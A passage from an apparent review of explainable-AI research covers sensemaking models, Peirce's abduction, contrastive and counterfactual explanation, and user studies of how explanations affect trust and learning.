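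The model is better at describing such episodes afterward than at predicting them. Someone who meets a surprise may keep the frame, question it or replace it, and the model includes all of these outcomes without giving the conditions for each. A designer therefore can't use it to predict how large an error will make an analyst reconsider. It can still guide interviews, in which a researcher can look for the observations a user based the first frame on and what the user did with the first observation that didn't fit.

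### Where explaining starts and stops

The psychology team's literature review presents the Data/Frame model alongside three others. Each of the four came from watching or describing a different kind of explaining, which accounts for some of their differences.

| Model | What it describes | Who explains to whom | Where the process starts and stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and Johnson (1993) | Experts teaching novices to analyze statistical data | One person to another | It follows a task from one subgoal to the next until the task is complete |
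| Krull and Anderson (1997) | How a person accounts for an event | A person to himself or herself | It starts with noticing an event and ends with resolving the problem it poses |
| Pirolli and Card (2005) | Intelligence analysts working through many sources | Mainly a person to himself or herself | It runs from raw sources to a finished report |
| Data/Frame (2006) | Experienced people in confusing situations | Mainly a person to himself or herself | It has no fixed start or end |

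In Johnson and Johnson's transcripts, the experts spread out their explanations, adding facts or instructions when the novice had just completed a subgoal. The other studies did not report this. Krull and Anderson's diagram is a series of yes-or-no decisions, in the style of engineering models of control.

In Pirolli and Card's model, analysts gather documents, pull out the useful pieces, arrange them into a structure and build a case from it. They can go back at any stage, for instance to look for more evidence about a hypothesis. Pirolli and Card generalized the search part into a theory of information foraging, which compares people looking for information to animals looking for food. Both weigh what they may find against the effort of finding it.

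Mueller and colleagues object that every model except Data/Frame assumes that explaining has a clear beginning and end. This is a little unfair to Pirolli and Card, whose analysts repeatedly return to earlier steps, though they do finish with a report. Mueller and colleagues raise the point because a machine-learning system may keep learning after people start using it. Its limits then shift, and an explanation that was once accurate may become misleading. They call this the moving target problem and conclude that users need to keep exploring the system as they work, especially when it is near its limits or making errors.

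The objection is weaker if the system does not change, since a user could in principle learn its limits once and stop. Most users will stop anyway because they have work to do, and the review itself lists the finding that some people are content with a superficial explanation. A designer can't use a model with no end point to predict when users will stop, and those who stop exploring too early are the most likely to miss where the system fails.

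### Seventy-three explanations

None of the four models had come from people explaining intelligent machines, so the team looked for cases closer to DARPA's problem. In *Modeling the Process by Which People Try to Explain Complex Things*, Klein, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) examined existing records of 73 cases of explaining. They were most interested in cases about how complex systems or technologies work.

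Klein and colleagues drew two models from the cases, one of global explaining and one of local explaining, which begins when a device has done something surprising. In their account, explaining involves more than stating something correct. It also includes considering what the learner knows and how the learner sees the matter, and finding out whether the learner is satisfied.

The door screens illustrate why the learner's view matters so much. Suppose the participant who believed in the remote control asks a colleague why the screen is red when the manager seems free. "The main signal was sound" would be true but useless, because she thought the signals were reasons the manager was giving. "The computer picked up the manager's radio and mistook it for a conversation" would challenge her belief directly. To choose the better answer, the colleague would have to know or guess what she believed.

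In the team's cases, people often mixed global and local explanations. When describing how a device worked, they used particular incidents to illustrate a rule, and when accounting for one surprising incident, they generalized to others like it. The distinction helps sort the questions users ask, but it is a poor guide to how a designer should divide up the answers. A system that shows a picture with highlighted regions on one screen and describes its training on another separates information that a human explainer would give in the same few sentences.

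Klein and colleagues also say that the cases exposed several mistaken beliefs about how explaining happens. Hoffman, Mueller and Klein (2017) had already argued in *Explaining explanation, part 2* that myths about causal reasoning had misled philosophers, psychologists and programmers.

In 2019 Klein, Hoffman and Mueller described how people explain things to themselves, in a model called the Plausibility Cycle. A surprising event leads a person to build a story about its cause. The person then notices gaps in the story, tries to fill them and tests the result, sometimes reaching an insight that removes the surprise. Even a true story can have gaps. Someone may know that leaves change color in autumn because their chlorophyll breaks down, then wonder why it breaks down in autumn.

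A later version makes the gaps easier to find. Klein, Jalaeian and colleagues, in *The plausibility transition model for sensemaking* (2023), analyzed 23 cases in which people tried to make sense of complex situations. They represent a person's story as a string of states and have the person judge the plausibility of each step from one state to the next. For the burning house, the string might run from a fire in the basement, to heat rising through the floor, to a hot living room. An interviewer could ask about each step separately and identify the one a listener doubts, which a single rating of the whole story would hide. Twenty-three cases are enough to suggest such a model, but it would take new cases to show whether it also fits the way analysts reason about software.

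### Peirce and the surprising fact

Charles Sanders Peirce, an American philosopher and logician, had described something similar more than a century earlier. He called the reasoning from evidence to hypothesis that Lombrozo later wrote about abduction, and for him it began with a surprising fact. A deduction applies a rule to a case: all men are mortal and Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal. An induction generalizes from cases to a rule. An abduction proposes a cause, which requires knowledge beyond the fact itself and any stated premises. For example, people need to know how fires behave to see that a fire under the floor would make the heat, the quiet and the failure of the hose unsurprising.

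Later writers often compress this into one step called inference to the best explanation. In John and Susan Josephson's version, D is a collection of facts, hypothesis H would explain D if it were true, and no other hypothesis explains D as well, so H is probably true. Hoffman, Clancey and Mueller (2020), in *Explaining AI as an Exploratory Process*, think this leaves out most of what Peirce meant. From his scattered writings they piece together a longer process, in which a person observes something surprising, generates possible explanations, judges how plausible they are, and usually settles on one. The person then extends that explanation but treats it as tentative, watching for cases that would contradict it. Judging plausibility may involve probabilities but doesn't have to.

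They illustrate the last stage with an expert in blood testing, whom Jane Fraser and colleagues interviewed in the 1980s. Fraser's group wanted to build a program to teach people to identify antibodies, and asked the expert about cases where her first diagnosis had been wrong. The group set out to trace each error to a known bias, such as overestimating how likely a favored hypothesis is, and succeeded. But it also found that she knew about such biases and guarded against them by checking how common each condition was, looking for further evidence for or against her diagnosis, and checking how the technician had carried out the test. Users of an AI system also need that last kind of check, because an odd output may come from a bad photograph or a mistyped number, which an explanation of the algorithm would not reveal.

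Peirce is less clear on how many hypotheses a person needs to consider. He wrote that the abductive suggestion "comes to us like a flash", which sounds like a fire commander recognizing a fire. Choosing the "best" explanation, however, requires at least two candidates. Hoffman and colleagues note that "best" was not Peirce's word, but conclude that his full account involves comparing alternatives and so resembles sensemaking more than instant recognition. They admit one difference, which is that Peirce's stages run in sequence, while in the Data/Frame model the frame also determines what the person later counts as data.

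Comparing candidate explanations can be very hard to automate. Tom Bylander and colleagues showed in 1991 that finding an explanation that is plausible, covers all the data and contains nothing unnecessary is, in general, NP-hard. No known method solves every such problem without computing time growing explosively with the size of the problem. Hypotheses that exclude one another, or cancel one another's effects, are among the causes of this difficulty. People settle for a good enough explanation and stay willing to change it, roughly as Peirce described.

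Hoffman and colleagues take the similarity between Peirce's account, the Data/Frame model and the Plausibility Cycle as a sign that all three describe much the same thing. They may be right, but the similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because Klein and Hoffman helped create both modern models. The team also assembled the version of Peirce's account that it compares with them.

In practice, explaining an AI system means letting people explore it. Hoffman and colleagues want tools that help users discover when a system works well, when it doesn't, and why, and share what they find with other users. Their colleagues' review suggests what such tools could do. With "adjustable replay", a user returns the system to an earlier state and runs a case again with one feature changed. Someone who suspects that an image classifier does poorly on night-time pictures could darken a daytime picture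 and see whether the classifier's answer changes. With cloning, a user resets a copy of the system to its state before training, trains it on different data and compares the results.

Hoffman and colleagues also claim that their analysis explains why some explainable AI projects do better than others. They say most systems offer only local explanations and don't help users explore the system's limits. The claim is plausible, but they don't compare projects' results to support it. A fair test would give one group of users tools for exploring those limits and another group ordinary explanations, then see which group relied on the system at the right times.

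### From a human explainer to a machine

The team's research on human explainers matters to DARPA only if machines should explain as people do, and Mueller and colleagues think they should. Their review states that a good computer-generated explanation meets the same criteria as a good human one, and that AI researchers have recognized this since the 1980s. But in 2017 Peter Norvig, Google's research chief, remarked on the irony of expecting explanations from computers when people can be so bad at giving them.

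The evidence about people has problems too. A collection of recorded explanations depends on what someone thought worth recording, so it is less likely to include an explanation that left everyone mildly confused than one that cleared things up. If the floor had held, the lieutenant's retreat would have seemed a puzzling lapse, and Klein might never have heard about it. Interviews about critical incidents are also subject to errors of memory. The lieutenant believed in his sixth sense until someone questioned him, so the explanation based on heat and noise is partly the interviewer's work. The 73 cases have no comparison group, so they can show what explainers do but not which of their actions help the learner.

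In the team's cases, people explained devices to other people, whereas an explainable AI system has to explain itself, and to someone whose beliefs it can't easily discover. People who work together have common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share and know that they share, and they can ask a question or notice a frown. Tutoring systems came closest to working out what a user believes. Maxim Makatchev and colleagues built one that read students' essays on physics problems, treated each essay as an incomplete and possibly faulty proof, and inferred the reasoning most likely behind it, so that it could respond to the student's actual mistake. But Hoffman and colleagues warn against confusing such a program's model of a student with what the student really thinks.

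They wrote in 2020 that it seemed too much to ask explainable systems to also understand language, reason about the world and hold a meaningful dialog. Chatbots have since made the conversation itself easy, but a fluent reply to a user's "why?" can be wrong about how the program reached its output. A human explainer who had studied the program would be less likely to make that mistake.

Lamia Alam, a member of the team's wider group, tested the inference directly. She studied how physicians explain diagnoses to patients and found that they often give a rationale, the reasoning behind the conclusion. She then had people use a simulated AI system for diagnosis. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021), in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, report that the system's written rationales did not make users more satisfied, and they suggest that pictures and examples may work better. The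 physicians' timing was a better guide than their choice of explanation. They had used different explanations at different points in a diagnosis, and the system's explanations affected users' trust and satisfaction only at critical points, when it was making errors or the diagnosis was changing. This fits the idea that explaining starts with a surprise. Neither result shows whether users understood the system, since satisfaction and trust can rise without understanding.

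The team's broader reply is that a machine need not imitate a human explainer. Hoffman, Miller and Clancey (2022) observe in *Psychology and AI at a Crossroads* that much research assumes the AI generates and presents an explanation, and the user then understands and performs better. If users do most of the explaining themselves, as the Plausibility Cycle implies, a system can help by giving them material to work with, and it doesn't have to diagnose every misunderstanding. *Scorecard for Self-Explaining Capabilities of AI Systems* (Klein, Hoffman and Mueller, 2021) gives developers a way to judge how well a system supports this effort. The proposal that users share their discoveries also brings back a human explainer who knows what colleagues are likely to get wrong.

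The reply leaves the user with more to do, and a busy analyst may not do it. Designers can still learn from people who explain machines, whether as a job or on request, if they test the results on users. *Human-Generated Explanations of Inferences in Bayesian Networks*, a 2020 case study, collected experts' explanations of what follows from a network of probabilities, as examples for machines to emulate. These experts were explaining the same kind of calculation that a program performs, so the human case is closer to the machine's. One of DARPA's technical teams similarly studied shoutcasters, the live commentators on video-game matches.

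### Explanations that a user can dispute

Researchers at the University of Birmingham have since adapted the Data/Frame model to cover two parties. In *A Human-Centred Process Model for Explainable AI*, Baber, McCormick and Apperly (2022) describe an explainer and an "explainee" who face the same situation. Each attends to certain features of it and has a rationale for why those features matter, which Baber and colleagues call relevance. Relevance may be based on the features themselves, a cluster of them, a belief about what causes what, or a policy that links situations to actions. Explaining is the attempt to align the two people's features and rationales, and either person may resist.

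They illustrate this with an exercise for intelligence analysts about boxes that travel by yacht from Brittany to England and then by van. One piece of evidence describes the contents as machine parts, another describes them as electricals, and a third mentions shoeboxes of white powder. An analyst can point out these phrases to a colleague, but the explanation works only if the colleague also accepts that the descriptions refer to the same thing and that some are probably lies. The colleague can object that the analyst has picked the wrong phrases, or accept them and ask what would follow if the boxes really held electrical goods.

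Baber and colleagues argue that few AI systems allow for objections of this sort. A financial program that displays the features behind an alert gives the trader no way to question why those features count. A lending program that lists the rules an applicant passed or failed does better because its rationale is visible, but a loan officer may still have no way to ask what would happen if one of the applicant's figures changed. Heat maps color the parts of an image that most affected the output but leave the user to guess why those parts mattered. These are judgments about a handful of examples, and some of the gaps would be easier to close than others. Having a program recalculate with a different figure is much easier than getting a deep network to supply a rationale.

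An earlier experiment by Morar and Baber shows how much depends on the person and the computer looking at the same thing. Participants managed traffic at highway ramps using a map and a chart of traffic flow. They chose an action and gave a reason, compared their answer with the computer's, and decided whether to change it. The computer was sometimes wrong. Many participants treated its answer as something to confirm. This is most dangerous when a system is right more than about 80 percent of the time but not always, because only close checking will catch the remaining errors. People often missed that the computer had identified a different ramp from theirs. They also failed to notice when it had misread the chart, especially when it had the ramp wrong too.

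## Why do people ask "why this rather than that"?

A participant in the traffic experiment who did notice that the computer had picked a different ramp would naturally have asked why it picked that ramp rather than hers. Philosophers call this a contrastive question. Its fact is what happened (the computer picked that ramp), and its foil is the alternative that did not happen (the computer picked hers). Many philosophers and psychologists argue that almost every "why" question has a foil, even if nobody mentions it. If they are right, a program asked only "why?" is given the fact but not the foil.

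### Fact and foil

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen used the question of why Adam ate the apple to show that the same question can have different answers, depending on the alternatives the asker has in mind. The asker may wonder why Adam, rather than someone else, ate it, why he ate the apple rather than a pear, or why he ate it rather than leaving it alone. Van Fraassen therefore defined a why-question by its topic (the fact to be explained), a set of alternatives, and a standard for which answers are relevant. The alternatives and the standard are normally clear from the conversation without anyone stating them.

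The social psychologist Denis Hilton (1991) argued that a condition common to the fact (what happened) and the foil (what could have happened instead) does not explain the fact. His example was the United States' decision to drop the atomic bomb on Japan. The war was a necessary condition, because the United States would not have dropped the bomb in peacetime. But the two countries would also have been at war if the United States had decided not to drop it, so the war does not explain the decision.

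In 1990, the philosopher Peter Lipton stated what a good answer must contain in a rule called the Difference Condition, which *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) quotes. To explain why P happened rather than Q, a person must cite something that helped to cause P and that had no corresponding event in the case where Q, the foil, failed to happen. Suppose Smith contracted paresis, a late effect of untreated syphilis, and Jones did not. If only Smith had syphilis, that explains why he rather than Jones fell ill. If both had it, syphilis still caused Smith's paresis but does not explain why Jones stayed free of it.

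The condition also spares people from giving complete explanations. David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, held that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history. That history goes back to the Big Bang, so nobody could give all of it. Lewis's definition leaves open which part to give, and the foil determines it. In Lipton's *Making a Difference*, an Indian peasant explains a famine by the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization blames the government for not storing enough food. They could agree on every fact and still give these different explanations, because the peasant is comparing this year with other years and the official is comparing India with other countries.

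Lewis proposed explaining a contrast by citing a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil. His example was why he visited Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. Monash's invitation explains this, but his wish to see friends doesn't, because he had friends in both places. Lipton objected that this rule accepts some causes that don't explain the contrast. If Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still satisfy the rule, because it would not have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer explain his choice.

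Lipton admitted that his condition was too simple. He had no general account of when two events "correspond", and the condition alone doesn't explain why Oxford's failure to invite Lewis matters but Cambridge's doesn't. It also fits badly when there is only one case, as when someone asks why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell. Fact and foil usually differ in more than one way, so an explainer needs a way to choose between the differences, especially when they have opposing effects.

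Some philosophers reject the claim that every "why" question has a foil. Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber think people also ask plain questions because they are curious how something came about, and that a good answer traces an unbroken chain of causes. They agree that people tend to ask contrastive questions when something surprises them. Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, describes a compatibilist view that the dispute is about language, not about what explanation is. The dispute matters little for the design of AI systems. An analyst surprised by an alert has a foil in mind, but a new user curious about how the system works may not.

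### A raven, a crow and a gull

An invented bird classifier shows how much the foil can change an explanation. The classifier gives each species points for each feature of the bird in a photograph, adds them up, and picks the species with the highest total. In one photograph, it detects a large black bird with a wedge-shaped tail.

| Feature | Raven | Crow | Gull | Raven's lead over crow | Raven's lead over gull |
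|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black plumage | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Wedge-shaped tail | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Large size | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 8.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 7 |

The program answers "raven". A tool that ranks features by their contribution to the raven score would put black plumage first, with 5 of the 8.5 points. That ranking is accurate but useless to a birdwatcher who expected a crow, because black plumage also adds 5 points to the crow score. The raven's 3-point lead comes from the tail, which accounts for 2 points, and the size, which accounts for 1. For someone who expected a gull, plumage is the main difference and size makes none, because the program gives large birds the same points for raven and gull.

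Lipton's difficulty with several differences arises when they conflict. Suppose the bird is small, and small size adds 0.5 to the score for raven and 1.5 to the score for crow. Raven still scores higher, 7.5 to 6.5, but size now favors crow. "Because of its tail" is still a correct contrastive answer, but "because of its tail, despite its size" is a better one for a user who has to decide whether to believe the program.

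Deep neural networks do not add up a few named features, so engineers who want a table of each feature's contribution have to approximate one. A contrast computed from a poor approximation will be wrong, even if it fits the user's question.

### What would have changed the answer

Lipton's condition requires a causal difference, so it depends on what counts as a cause. The philosopher James Woodward holds that one thing causes another if someone could change the second by intervening on the first alone. A barometer falls before a storm, but moving its needle by hand does not change the weather. The idea suits computer programs because an engineer can change one input, keep the others fixed, and run the program again.

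In the bird example, suppose white plumage adds 5 to gull and nothing to raven or crow. If the engineer turns the bird white, raven falls to 3.5 and gull rises to 6.5, so the answer changes. Black plumage is therefore a cause of the answer "raven", though it accounts for none of the lead over crow. If a fan-shaped tail adds 2 to crow and nothing to raven, giving the bird such a tail makes crow win by 7.5 to 6.5. Shrinking the bird does not change the answer, though its size accounted for a third of the lead over crow.

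These experiments produce counterfactual explanations, which describe how the input would have to differ for the output to differ, such as "if the bird had a fan-shaped tail, the program would have labeled it a crow". A contrastive explanation compares two outputs for the same input. The two are easy to confuse, and they are nearly the same when the program has only two possible answers.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl gave computer scientists a formal definition of an actual cause, the cause of one particular event. They describe a situation with variables linked by equations. In outline, a set of facts caused an outcome if the facts and the outcome both occurred, the outcome would not have occurred had those facts been different in some way, and the set contains nothing superfluous. Black plumage qualifies as a cause of "raven", but black plumage together with the tail does not, because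 the plumage is enough by itself.

The simplified definition has trouble with backup causes. Suppose a man presses his car remote just after his wife has unlocked the door with her key. The remote would have unlocked the door if she had not used the key, so her key seems to have made no difference. Halpern and Pearl's full definition allows the test to hold other facts fixed, including the fact that the remote did not unlock the door, and the key then counts as the cause. Explanation tools can have the same problem. If a network can recognize a bird from either its beak or its tail, hiding only one will not change the answer, and an engineer who tests each separately may conclude that neither matters.

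People also seem to use counterfactuals when they judge causes. Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues tracked the eyes of participants who watched two balls collide and decided what would have happened without the collision. The participants' gaze followed the path one of the balls would have taken.

### Mechanisms and simple causes

An answer can cite a real cause and still leave people dissatisfied. Psychologists distinguish information about covariation (which things occur together) from information about mechanism (the steps by which one thing leads to another). In experiments reported in *The Role of Covariation Versus Mechanism Information in Causal Attribution* (Ahn et al., 1995), people sought out and preferred information about mechanisms. For example, when asked to find the cause of a driver's accident on a particular road, they tended to look for a process that could produce a crash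 rather than for statistics about that driver or that road.

In *Explanations and Causal Judgments Are Differentially Sensitive to Covariation and Mechanism Information*, Nadya Vasilyeva and Lombrozo report that people judge "A caused B" and "B happened because of A" differently. Information about mechanism, or how A leads to B, matters more when people rate how good an explanation is than when they judge the strength of a cause. A list of feature scores does not describe how the features led to the output, so users may find it a poor explanation even if they accept that the features mattered.

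People also prefer explanations with fewer causes. In Lombrozo (2007), *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, participants read about an alien with two symptoms. Either one disease could explain both symptoms, or two diseases could explain one each. When the probabilities were equal, people preferred the single disease. In other experiments, many people chose the single disease even when the pair was more probable. They accepted the pair only when it was about four times as likely.

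Lombrozo also found that people abandoned their preference for the simpler explanation when the probabilities clearly favored the complex one.

Later experiments suggest that the preference for simple explanations depends on the problem. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* had 544 adults compare a simple explanation with a complex one. The preference for simplicity was strongest when one cause competed with two causes of two separate effects, as in the alien problem. It was modest when one cause competed with two that together produced a single effect, and it reversed in another arrangement. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) discuss one reason the preference may be sensible, which is that if diseases are rare, having one is generally more likely than having two. In *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions*, Jones reports a different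 reason from Ori Friedman and colleagues. Their seven experiments with 2,820 people found that the preference may come from a general liking for reaching goals efficiently, rather than from anything specific to explanations.

Designers who use contrast to shorten an explanation may mislead users. "Because of its tail" names one cause and sounds complete, but a real classifier may separate ravens from crows by dozens of small differences. A user who sees only the largest difference may come to think that tails decide far more cases than they do. This is a guess, since nobody in the alien experiments was using an AI system, but a researcher could test it by asking users how often each feature changes the program's answer.

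### Miller's review and DARPA's question

Much of this research reached AI engineers through Tim Miller's article *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, complained that engineers mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He argued that people who understand a decision model well are badly placed to judge whether it makes sense to anyone else.

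Miller's review draws three main conclusions about everyday explanations. They are contrastive, since people ask why P happened rather than Q. They are selected, since people expect only one or two causes out of a possibly endless number, and various biases affect the choice. They are also social, because explainers fit them to what they think the listener believes. He adds that citing probabilities works less well than citing causes. A statistical pattern rarely satisfies anyone unless the explainer also gives its cause.

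Whether an explanation is good depends on the foil, the alternative the person asking has in mind. In one of Miller's examples, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the person expected her to leave the door shut, but a bad one if the person wondered why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either. The explainer needs the foil to select a cause well, and must work it out from what the other person knows.

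In the 2019 version of the psychology team's review, Mueller and colleagues call Miller's paper an excellent review of theories of explanation in the philosophy of science. The two reviews overlap a good deal, and both use Lombrozo's experiments, Peirce's abduction and the Josephsons' version of it. But Miller covers only explanations of particular facts, arguing that users lose trust when they cannot follow a particular decision. Mueller and colleagues also wanted users to understand a system in general and find its limits. They treat contrast more as something for the user to do than as a property of an answer, and recommend tasks in which users compare or correct a system's outputs.

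Miller also writes that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if the aim is to win a user's trust. This might suit an app that encourages people to exercise, but it fits DARPA's purpose badly, where the user may be an analyst facing a false alarm.

DARPA had listed a contrastive question before Miller's review appeared. "Why not something else?" is the second of the six questions that Gunning gave the user. In a program update from November 2017, DARPA paired each question with what a user of a successful system should be able to say, in this case "I understand why not". The same slide has a sample explanation for a picture of a cat: it has fur, whiskers and claws, and a further feature that the slide shows as an image. The words answer "why did you do that?", but dogs also have fur, whiskers and claws, so a user who thought the animal was a dog would have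 to rely on the image to understand why it isn't one.

The phrase "something else" also doesn't specify the foil. Some of DARPA's technical teams planned to supply one. Raytheon BBN's four kinds of explanation included arguments against the alternative answers, and Rutgers planned to show users examples that resembled the case and examples that did not.

### Whose foil?

A program usually has only the input, its output and the user's click on a "why?" button, so it has to guess the foil. Many researchers use the model's second-highest-scoring answer as the foil. In the bird example that would be crow, which is a sensible guess, but the runner-up depends on how the model works, and the user may have been thinking of an answer the model scored near zero.

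*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) lets the user name the foil. BDI agents are programs that choose actions by consulting explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, so their reasons are easier to extract than a neural network's. In the paper's example, an agent fetches its own staff card so that it can get coffee from a kitchen. When asked why it did so, it gives six reasons, including that it wanted kitchen coffee and that a colleague named Ann was not in her office. When asked why it fetched its own card rather than a colleague's, it gives two reasons: it had a card, and it preferred using its own. If the user names no foil, the program keeps every reason that would matter against any possible alternative, which avoids leaving out a relevant reason but makes the explanation longer.

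A contrastive explanation can be much shorter than a full one. Winikoff generated 1,000 random decision structures and compared the two kinds of explanation. Once full explanations had more than ten reasons, the typical contrastive one stayed about the same length even as the full ones got longer.

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, predicted the foil instead. The task was to choose the best of seven kinds of exercise for a fictional person with certain goals, abilities and preferences. They collected choices from people without special training and used them to build a simple model of how such people choose. The explanation compared the AI's recommendation with the other exercise that, according to this model, people were most likely to choose. They found the differences much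 as in the bird table, by scoring both exercises on each consideration and subtracting. GPT-4, a language model, put the result into prose and added facts, such as that running counts as cardio.

If a system predicts the foil, the user doesn't have to state it, but the prediction is only as good as the system's model of the user. Buçinca and colleagues modeled the average person, although people's choices varied widely. The foil may be easier to find in medicine. In an earlier study by Maia Jacobs and colleagues, clinicians wanted to know why a system departed from the standard treatment, which a designer can look up.

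### Trials with people

Buçinca and colleagues then tested their explanations on 628 people. Participants chose exercises for five fictional people without help, for fourteen more with or without an AI's help, and for a final five without help. The researchers simulated the AI and set it to be right about 71 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for unaided people.

| What participants saw | Correct on the final five, adjusted for the first five |
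|---|---|
| No AI | 32% |
| The AI's choice with ordinary reasons | 39% |
| The AI's choice against a random foil | 41% |
| The AI's choice against the participant's own first answer | 43% |
| The AI's choice against a predicted foil | 47% |

The group with predicted foils learned more than the group with ordinary reasons (p = .02), a small to moderate effect (d = 0.35). Their advantage over the group with random foils was less certain (p = .09). Asking people for their own answer first gave the program a perfect foil, but these participants did not clearly learn more than the group with ordinary reasons, and they felt less competent and less free to choose. Overall, how competent people felt was unrelated to how much they had learned.

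Contrast did not help people catch the AI's mistakes. Participants followed about 58 percent of its bad recommendations, whether the explanations used predicted foils or ordinary reasons. This is partly because, whenever the AI was wrong, the experiment used a foil that was even worse. A reason to prefer raven to crow doesn't help if the bird is a rook. Participants who gave their own answers first did no better, following 59 percent of the bad recommendations. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people find an argument directed against their own answer persuasive. An analyst who has correctly dismissed an alert would face the same kind of argument for taking it seriously.

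Winikoff compared full, contrastive and no explanations for a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, and analyzed answers from 104 people. People given contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than people given full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust in the two systems was 3.5 and 3.67 with contrastive explanations, about 3 for both with full explanations, and 3.33 and 3.5 with none. Neither kind of explanation raised trust significantly above the level with no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people given full explanations were less sure that the system had acted correctly than people given none, possibly because long explanations gave them more to doubt.

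Participants preferred contrastive answers in two scenarios and full answers in two others. In one of the latter, the contrastive answer explained why a robot flipped a pancake with a spatula rather than by tossing it, but left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suggests that participants plausibly preferred the full answer because they wanted to know why the robot didn't wait a little longer, and recommends letting users state the alternative they have in mind, called the foil. Both systems behaved properly, so the results cannot show whether contrastive answers help people distrust a system that behaves improperly.

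Opinions of contrastive explanations are more favorable than measures of performance. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), people supervised software that steers ships away from collisions. They generally found contrastive explanations useful, especially when they could compare the proposed maneuver with another one, but they also reported more work. One participant thought the explanations could speed up reactions when several ships were involved, but this was an opinion, not a measured result.

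Counterfactual explanations have a mixed record. In a loan-decision experiment, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants who received them reported understanding the AI's information less well than people who got no explanation (p = .039). They also understood their explanations less well than people who saw which features had counted (p = .015). When about 200 people rated counterfactuals in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), feasibility (roughly, whether someone could make the change described) and trust best predicted their satisfaction. A loan applicant can act on "if your debt were lower" but not on "if you were ten years younger", though both may be equally true of the program.

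### From single contrasts to the whole system

Even good contrasts may not give a user a general understanding of a system. A classifier of 200 bird species has 19,900 pairs of species to compare. Nobody will study them all, and a user who did would still not learn that the classifier performs poorly in fog, because fog affects every pair. Each contrast explains one output, while two of DARPA's six questions are about when the system succeeds and when it fails.

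Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, tested whether such knowledge carries over. They asked 236 people to estimate house prices with an AI's help. One group saw no explanation, and another saw how much each feature mattered. A third saw point counterfactuals, which describe one alternative house that would have led to a different prediction, and a fourth saw intervals, which give a range of values for each feature. People who saw intervals estimated prices more accurately than people who saw no explanation. The advantage of point counterfactuals was not significant (p = .079).

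Röber and colleagues found no significant difference between the types of explanation, although they call intervals superior. The better estimates may not reflect understanding, because participants could see the AI's prediction and tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves. Anyone who simply stayed closer to the AI's prediction would have scored better.

In the next, stricter block of trials, participants saw only the description of a house and had to predict both its price and the AI's estimate. No group did significantly better than the others at either, so the explanations did not measurably help people predict the AI's estimates. In the final block, participants chose between their own estimate and the AI's, and the interval group chose the AI's more often than the group without explanations did. When the researchers hid three of the ten features, that difference disappeared,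 and every group chose the AI's estimate more than half the time.

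## What do users have to explain to themselves?

The people who estimated house prices with an AI's help saw accurate explanations of individual estimates. To predict the AI's estimate for a new house, they would have had to combine those explanations themselves. Psychologists call this self-explanation, a learner's effort to work out and state why something is so.

Computer scientists use a similar term, "self-explaining system," for a program that accounts for its own behavior. Klein and colleagues, on the psychology team, added to the confusion by putting the "self-explaining capabilities" of AI systems in a report's title, though the report's scale grades how well a system helps its user do the explaining. A program can describe its own workings at length, but a user who does no explaining may learn very little.

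### Students who explain as they read

Michelene Chi and colleagues (1989) had university students read the opening chapters of a physics textbook, study three worked examples while thinking aloud, and then solve problems. In one example, a block hangs from three strings tied in a knot, and the book tells the reader to treat the knot as the body on which the forces act. Some students stopped to explain this choice to themselves, reasoning that the three forces meet at the knot and must cancel because it doesn't move. Others read on. The four students who did best solved 82 percent of the problems and had produced about 15 such explanations per example, compared with 46 percent and about three for the four who did worst.

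Those eight students decided for themselves how much to explain, so the comparison can't show that explaining caused the success. Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) therefore asked 14 eighth-grade students to read a text about the circulatory system and explain each line to themselves after reading it, while ten others read the text twice. Scores rose by 32 percent in the first group and 22 percent in the second. The prompted students who explained most all ended with a correct mental model of the circulation, while many of the others did not.

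Later research supports the effect. Bisra and colleagues (2018) combined 69 comparisons from 64 reports and found that learners prompted by a teacher or program to explain did better than others by about half a standard deviation (g = 0.55).

Chi argues that a text always leaves things out, and that learners who explain it to themselves fill the gaps from what they already know. Explaining also exposes conflicts between the text and what they believed before. A heat map leaves out much more than a textbook does, so its user has more gaps to fill. Chi could grade her students against what physiologists know about the heart, and a teacher could have corrected them, but a user of a deep neural network seldom finds out whether a guess about the system was right. Similarly, nobody corrected the office worker who explained the door screen to herself by supposing that her manager set it by remote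 control.

Explaining can harm learning even when the learner gets feedback. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) ran two experiments, one about artifacts and one about people, in which participants learned to sort examples into two categories. When a tempting pattern had exceptions, participants who had to explain why each example belonged to its category learned less well than those who did not. They looked for a broad rule and kept to it even though it failed for the exceptions. In these experiments the search for patterns caused the harm, whereas the psychology team's literature review attributes it to explanations that fail to encourage such a search.

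Showing users an AI system's errors may not keep them from overgeneralizing, since the learners in the experiments overgeneralized even though they saw the exceptions. For example, an analyst who has worked out that an algorithm's alerts are sound when several sources agree could miss the cases in which those sources are all copying each other.

### What the experiments tested without saying so

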